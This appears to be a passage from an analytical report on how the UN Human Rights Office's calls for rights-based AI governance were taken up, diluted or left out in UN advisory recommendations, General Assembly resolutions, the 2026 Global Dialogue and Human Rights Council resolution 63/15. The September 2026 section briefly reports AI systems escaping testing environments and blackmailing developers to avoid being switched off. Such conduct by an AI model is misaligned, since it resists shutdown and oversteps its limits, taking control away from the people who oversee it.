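| 6. Global AI data framework | Data standards for "rights-based accountability" | None named |
| 7. AI office in the UN Secretariat | None | Possible source of seconded staff |

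Human rights have a weak operative role in the second, fourth and sixth recommendations. Under the dialogue's mandate, the office could put a rights problem on the agenda, but governments would only have to discuss it. The training network could teach officials to question a vendor's claims. The data framework would set common standards for where training data come from and how developers use them, but the members specified that it would not create new data rights or prescribe how existing rights apply internationally.

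None of the recommendations makes anything conditional on respect for human rights. The global fund was the best opportunity to set such a condition, because applicants would have wanted its money. For example, a ministry without enough computing power could have asked the fund to help train a welfare-scoring model. The fund would have paid for testing tools, but the recommendation did not require an assessment of the effects on claimants first, although the fund's eventual managers could have added that requirement.

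Human rights due diligence is also missing from all seven recommendations. The final report mentions the Guiding Principles as an example of the UN's experience working with companies on accountability and remedy, but does not recommend that governments make them compulsory.

The office's suggested roles were also minor. It would have joined discussions on standards led by technical organizations, and the members named it as one of six UN bodies that could provide staff for the AI office. For the steering committee that would help run the new work, they named the UN bodies for telecommunications, for trade and development, and for education and culture. The human rights office would have had to qualify as one of the "other relevant" entities.

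### The agency that the members did not propose

The Advisory Body's terms of reference allowed it to propose an international AI agency. It considered one in which human rights would have had a stronger role, but decided not to recommend it. The agency its members sketched could monitor AI systems capable of causing "grave breaches of human rights", investigate misuse, verify that states met their obligations and coordinate remedies after safety incidents. This is much closer to the independent oversight that the office had requested.

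Some organizations had asked for a body with "muscle and teeth". The members replied that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with enforcement powers, and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organization. Respondents to the interim report had also said that states would need to agree on treaty obligations before any institution could enforce them.

The UN AI Advisory Body listed developments that might justify reconsidering: AI that nobody can control or contain, signs of superintelligence, and systems that nobody can trace to a responsible person, company or state. A welfare algorithm that wrongly cuts off thousands of families would meet none of these thresholds, because the ministry running it is easy to identify and can switch it off.

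## UN resolutions and the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The Advisory Body could only recommend a scientific panel and a policy dialogue. The General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a vote, created them in August 2025. It had already adopted three resolutions that bear on AI and human rights, each without a vote. Such resolutions do not bind governments, but the Assembly can use them to set up UN bodies and decide what those bodies may discuss.

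### Three resolutions before the Dialogue

The General Assembly adopted resolution 78/213, on human rights and digital technologies, on 19 December 2023. The states behind it included the Netherlands and Mexico. The resolution covers digital technology in general and is based on a principle found in earlier UN texts, that people have the same rights online as offline.

The UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 78/265, on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, on 21 March 2024. Asia Business Daily's *UN General Assembly Adopts First AI-Related Resolution* describes it as the Assembly's first on AI. The United States led the negotiations, and China was among the states that supported it. Digital Watch's *UN AI resolution a significant global effort to harness AI* quotes Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, calling it a historic step towards "clear international norms for AI".

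Civil society groups mostly liked the result. In Derechos Digitales' *Finding the good in the first UN General Assembly resolution*, a coalition welcomed it because people far from the UN benefit when states clarify how human rights law applies to a new technology. ARTICLE 19 was pleased to find human rights mentioned throughout, and called the long list of technical, regulatory and educational measures "a useful menu of options", though governments can choose to adopt none of them.

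China led resolution 78/311, on building AI capacity in developing countries, which the Assembly adopted on 1 July 2024 with more than 140 co-sponsors. It treats AI mainly as a matter of access to training, infrastructure, shared knowledge and a non-discriminatory business environment. The last item matters to China because its companies cannot freely buy advanced American chips.

### A phrase that travelled

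A clause in resolution 78/265 matches a request from the office more closely than anything else the Assembly has adopted on AI. The table shows the clause beside the office's 2021 demand.

| | The office, 2021 | Resolution 78/265, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who should act | States | Member states and, where applicable, others |
| What they should do | Ban the application | "Refrain from or cease" using the system |
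| Which AI this covers | Applications that "cannot be operated in compliance with international human rights law" | Systems "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law" |
| Other risky AI | Moratorium on high-risk systems until safeguards exist | Stop using systems that pose "undue risks" to human rights |

The Assembly kept nearly the same test but called for refraining from use instead of a ban. A legal ban would stop companies from selling a prohibited system and agencies from running it, while a government that only refrains from using the system can still allow its sale. The Assembly also replaced the moratorium, which had a condition for ending it, with the word "undue", which each government can interpret for itself.

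IAPP's *UN adopts first AI resolution focused on safety* (2024), from an association of privacy professionals, describes a call to stop using AI "in ways that violate or pose risks to" human rights law. The clause's first test is narrower and covers only systems that nobody could run lawfully. Software that scores welfare applicants could in principle be run lawfully, with good data and a caseworker who can overrule it. An agency that runs it badly would therefore pass the first test, and only the "undue risks" test might cover its use.

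The wording is so close that coincidence is unlikely, and the office published its version two and a half years earlier, so it is reasonable to think that the office's language reached the negotiators. It could have come through the office's staff, a friendly delegation, a civil society group or another UN text that already used it. Only a negotiating draft, or an account from someone present at the negotiations, would show who proposed the clause and whether anyone had to be persuaded. The match also does not show that any government switched off a system because of the clause.

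### What resolution 79/325 created

The Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus on 26 August 2025, after negotiations led by Costa Rica and Spain. It created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity. They assess existing research in an annual report, which may inform policy but must not prescribe it. For example, the Panel could report that a type of facial recognition makes more errors on darker-skinned women, but it could not tell a police force to stop using it.

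Governments and others meet once a year in the Dialogue to compare approaches. It cannot adopt rules, and military AI is outside the remit of both the Dialogue and the other body the resolution covers. CIVICUS Lens' *AI governance*, from a global alliance of civil society organizations, criticizes the gaps this leaves on military and surveillance uses. The resolution sets terms of reference for the two bodies and bans nothing, although Telecom Live's *AI and the global rights mandate* reports that it prohibits mass surveillance technologies.

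Before negotiators settled those terms, Global Partners Digital and the civil society centre ECNL had asked for more. CADE's *GPD and ECNL call for rights-based design* summarizes their proposal for a Dialogue grounded in human rights law that would help identify AI uses incompatible with that law. The office's 2021 test mainly lacked a forum where it could be applied, and such a Dialogue would have provided one.

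States instead made human rights one of seven subjects for discussion, worded as "respect for and protection and promotion of human rights in the field of AI". The next item covers transparency, accountability and robust human oversight, "in a manner that complies with international law". The other subjects include capacity gaps, open-source software and AI's social and economic effects. The office had objected to the Compact for the same reason, that it treated human rights as one topic among several. But the list guaranteed human rights a place on the agenda, so the consultation included a set of questions on rights and oversight. IHRB, a think tank on business and human rights, answered the consultation questions in its *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026).

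### The office's session in Geneva

The first Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states. The organizers combined the two items on rights and oversight into one session and asked the office and the World Bank to lead it for the UN system. Peggy Hicks, a director at the office, opened the session, and the World Bank's representative thanked the office for "doing a lot of the heavy lifting". The office helped choose the questions and speakers, whereas in the two earlier processes it had mostly submitted requests from outside.

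Türk's speech presented AI as a question of power. The High Commissioner said that a new drug can take 10 to 15 years to reach the market, and asked whether anyone was taking the same care with AI. He compared the present with the years when powerful interests cast doubt on climate science and delayed action. He also referred to the land surveyor in Kafka's *The Castle*, who spends the novel trying to understand a system that nobody explains to him. A person refused credit by an algorithm, with nobody to ask why, is in a similar position.

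Türk described the office's advisory service as "set up under the Global Digital Compact", but in the Compact, states only acknowledged the office's existing efforts.

Speakers disagreed about whether existing law is enough. Sima Bahous, the head of UN Women, supported the office's view, saying that the principles are well established but implementation and accountability are missing. Almost one in four of the women activists, journalists and human rights defenders her agency surveyed had experienced AI-assisted online violence. Morocco's minister, Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni, replied that rights exist but seem insufficient. She said that an algorithm that manipulates a child's psychology causes harm that is hard to measure or even perceive, and asked how anyone could "audit our neurons". The office can answer that children's rights already cover such manipulation, but a court would still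 need evidence of the harm, and the minister's point was that such evidence may not exist.

The moderator, Canada's ambassador David Lametti, offered a partial workaround for that problem. He described a proposed Canadian law that would require companies to prove a chatbot safe before children could use it. The office's June 2026 report points towards the same reversal of the burden of proof, although Lametti did not credit the office with the idea.

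According to the programme in the UN transcript, the sessions were meant to produce "possible priority actions" for the Co-Chairs' summary. The Co-Chairs were the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. Such a summary is the chairs' own account, and governments do not negotiate its wording, so anything the office gained in it would be weaker than a clause in a resolution. The summary still had some value to diplomats, who by November were arguing over who had quoted it selectively.

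### States that left rights out

In *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholars Yohannes Eneyew Ayalew, José-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Fleur Johns report that the statement of the Group of 77 and China in Geneva did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Nor did the statements of Türkiye, Japan or a group of states that promotes cooperation on AI capacity-building. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay explicitly supported AI grounded in international human rights law. The scholars conclude that governments are divided over the need for a rights-based approach.

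The countries did not divide neatly by wealth. Japan, a rich country, left rights out, while Uruguay went further on rights than its own bloc, the Group of 77. Leaving rights out of a short speech is weak evidence of opposition, since all these governments had accepted human rights as a subject when they joined the consensus on resolution 79/325, but it does show which subjects they chose for their few minutes. Ayalew and colleagues think universal access to AI technology is the one recurring theme on which the Dialogue could deliver commitments.

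Russia drafted a resolution on the Panel and the Dialogue that puts development first. *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), from the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ, gives the government's account. The draft stresses technology transfer, cultural and linguistic diversity, digital sovereignty and closing the digital divide. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, said that some states had opposed prioritizing help for developing countries and had resisted concern about a few companies and countries controlling the technology. Critics had accused Russia of starting a parallel negotiation, quoting the Co-Chairs' summary selectively and paying too much attention to open-source technology. Chumakov said that Russia had removed the most contentious passages.

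The Assembly's economic committee approved the draft in late November by 79 votes to 57, and the full Assembly was due to consider it in December. РАПСИ reports 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which relies on a UN press release, reports 47. The Group of 77 has more than 130 members, so dozens of them did not vote for a draft written on their behalf.

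A better argument for putting development first than the one in Russia's draft is that some ministries need training and access to carry out human rights due diligence. A ministry with no computing power and no specialists cannot audit a vendor's welfare-scoring model, however clear its legal duty to do so. The office's own speakers in Geneva came close to making this argument. Spain's digital minister, Óscar López, warned that without action the Global South would "just serve as a battery for the greater powers". But the need for training does not justify leaving out of the offer the rights that the training would help to protect.

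The United States objects instead to the UN's authority over AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that his government rejected attempts by international bodies to centralize control of AI. In February 2026 the United States and Paraguay cast the only two votes against appointing the Panel's members, while 117 states voted in favour. Washington also objected to Russia's draft in November, as did the European Union. In March 2024, by contrast, American diplomats had steered the clause on unlawful AI through the Assembly. The office cannot meet the American objection with better legal arguments, because the objection would apply to any UN body.

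### September 2026: escape, blackmail and red lines

In February 2026, at a summit in New Delhi, Türk discussed the dangers of rapid AI expansion with UN News (2026), which listed inequity, bias and discrimination as the biggest human rights risk. In a speech in Geneva in July, he mentioned growing security risks from powerful systems but spoke mostly about oversight and unaccountable decisions, though the emphasis had changed by September.

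Türk opened the Human Rights Council's session on 7 September by siding with people in the industry who regard advanced AI as a possible "existential risk to humanity". According to Third World Network, a research and advocacy organization, his two examples of AI that is too powerful were a system that escapes its testing environment and one that blackmails its developers to avoid being turned off. He called for "cast-iron guarantees" on safety, independent verification and closer cooperation on security within the industry. At a minimum, he wanted the countries that host AI companies, and those in their supply chains, to agree on red lines, meaning things AI must never do or be used for.

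A week later, Türk sent an open letter to governments and AI developers, according to The New Indian Express' *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026). Its main requests to the countries that host frontier companies were to require companies to report serious incidents, to verify what AI systems can do, and to make human rights due diligence compulsory, according to a UN News article republished by Global Issues as *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’: Türk* (2026). Türk called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient" and urged China and the United States to align their rules so that companies could not play one against the other.

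UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'* reports that in June the Scientific Panel warned of "catastrophic harm" from AI, whether the technology acts alone or malicious people misuse it. Before the letter, OpenAI and Anthropic had also announced that their models had broken out of testing environments. Two days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for outside evaluation of models and cooperation between governments, and leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with it. Türk welcomed the essay but said governments also had to act. Because the companies were already asking for outside evaluation, it would be hard to credit the office if they later adopted it.

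The office had long asked for compulsory due diligence, and verification resembles the external audits it had wanted since 2021. Türk also wrote that people should judge AI's risks primarily by their impact on human rights, and Global Issues lists the rights to life, food, privacy, health and security among those he considered under threat. The office thus came to treat catastrophic risk as a threat to the right to life, alongside its concerns about discrimination and surveillance.

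The red lines are a bigger change. In 2021 the office wanted to ban AI applications that could not comply with human rights law, and its examples were government practices such as social scoring. An AI that escapes from a test has not yet violated anyone's rights. To prohibit that behaviour, states would need technical rules on what counts as an escape, who tests for it and how often, which human rights law does not contain. The office has little experience of such work, and most engineers who have it work for the companies under scrutiny.

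For years the office had sought wording that 193 governments could accept, but its requests on frontier AI now depend mainly on the United States and China. Türk won a second term in July despite opposition from the United States and Russia, according to Michael West Media's *AI could pose existential risk to humanity* (2026).

### What the Human Rights Council adopted

Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (2026) reports that countries were bringing competing AI proposals to the Council as the session opened. The main result was resolution 63/15 on AI and human rights, which the Council adopted without a vote on 6 October. Thirteen states from four UN regions sponsored it. In the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?*, Yuval Shany calls it the Council's first detailed resolution devoted only to AI's effects on human rights. Shany welcomes it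 but writes that it "falls short in several ways".

The resolution's preamble uses much of the office's vocabulary, including due diligence, impact assessment, meaningful human oversight and effective remedies. It also cites the Guiding Principles and the office's own work. The operative part, which contains the requests, is softer. The Council called on states to consider human rights when they write AI rules and to take "appropriate measures" against harm, with allowance for national contexts and capacities. Three weeks earlier, Türk had asked for due diligence to be compulsory, but the preamble describes it as a way to help states and companies find problems.

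The International Service for Human Rights (ISHR), a Geneva organization that supports human rights defenders, published civil society groups' reactions in *HRC63* (2026). The groups welcomed the attention to economic and social rights, the environment and the concentration of wealth from AI. They regretted that the text did not sufficiently address AI-enabled surveillance or freedom of assembly. States had also used vaguer language on surveillance in the Compact.

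A day before adopting 63/15, the Council agreed by consensus to a resolution on accessibility that China presented on behalf of 47 countries. According to the *People's Daily* (人民日报) report *人权理事会通过“无障碍建设促进所有人享有人权”决议* (2026), the resolution calls on states to develop digital technology in an innovative, inclusive, open, fair, safe and reliable way, with particular attention to ageing populations. The newspaper also reports that the office congratulated China on the resolution. Accessible technology serves the rights of older and disabled people, but providing it requires much less of a government than limiting its surveillance of them.

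States were more willing to discuss surveillance when the focus was on the people it endangers. In November the General Assembly's human rights committee adopted a Norwegian-led resolution on human rights defenders and new technologies, by 167 votes to 4 with 8 abstentions. It strengthens protections against unlawful surveillance and calls for more accountability from states and companies. ISHR's *UNGA81* (2026) traces the resolution's theme partly to a 2026 report by the UN Human Rights Office on the digital risks that defenders face. This connects the office to the resolution more directly than a shared phrase would, but the account comes from an advocacy group, and the resolution covers spyware and online attacks as well as AI.
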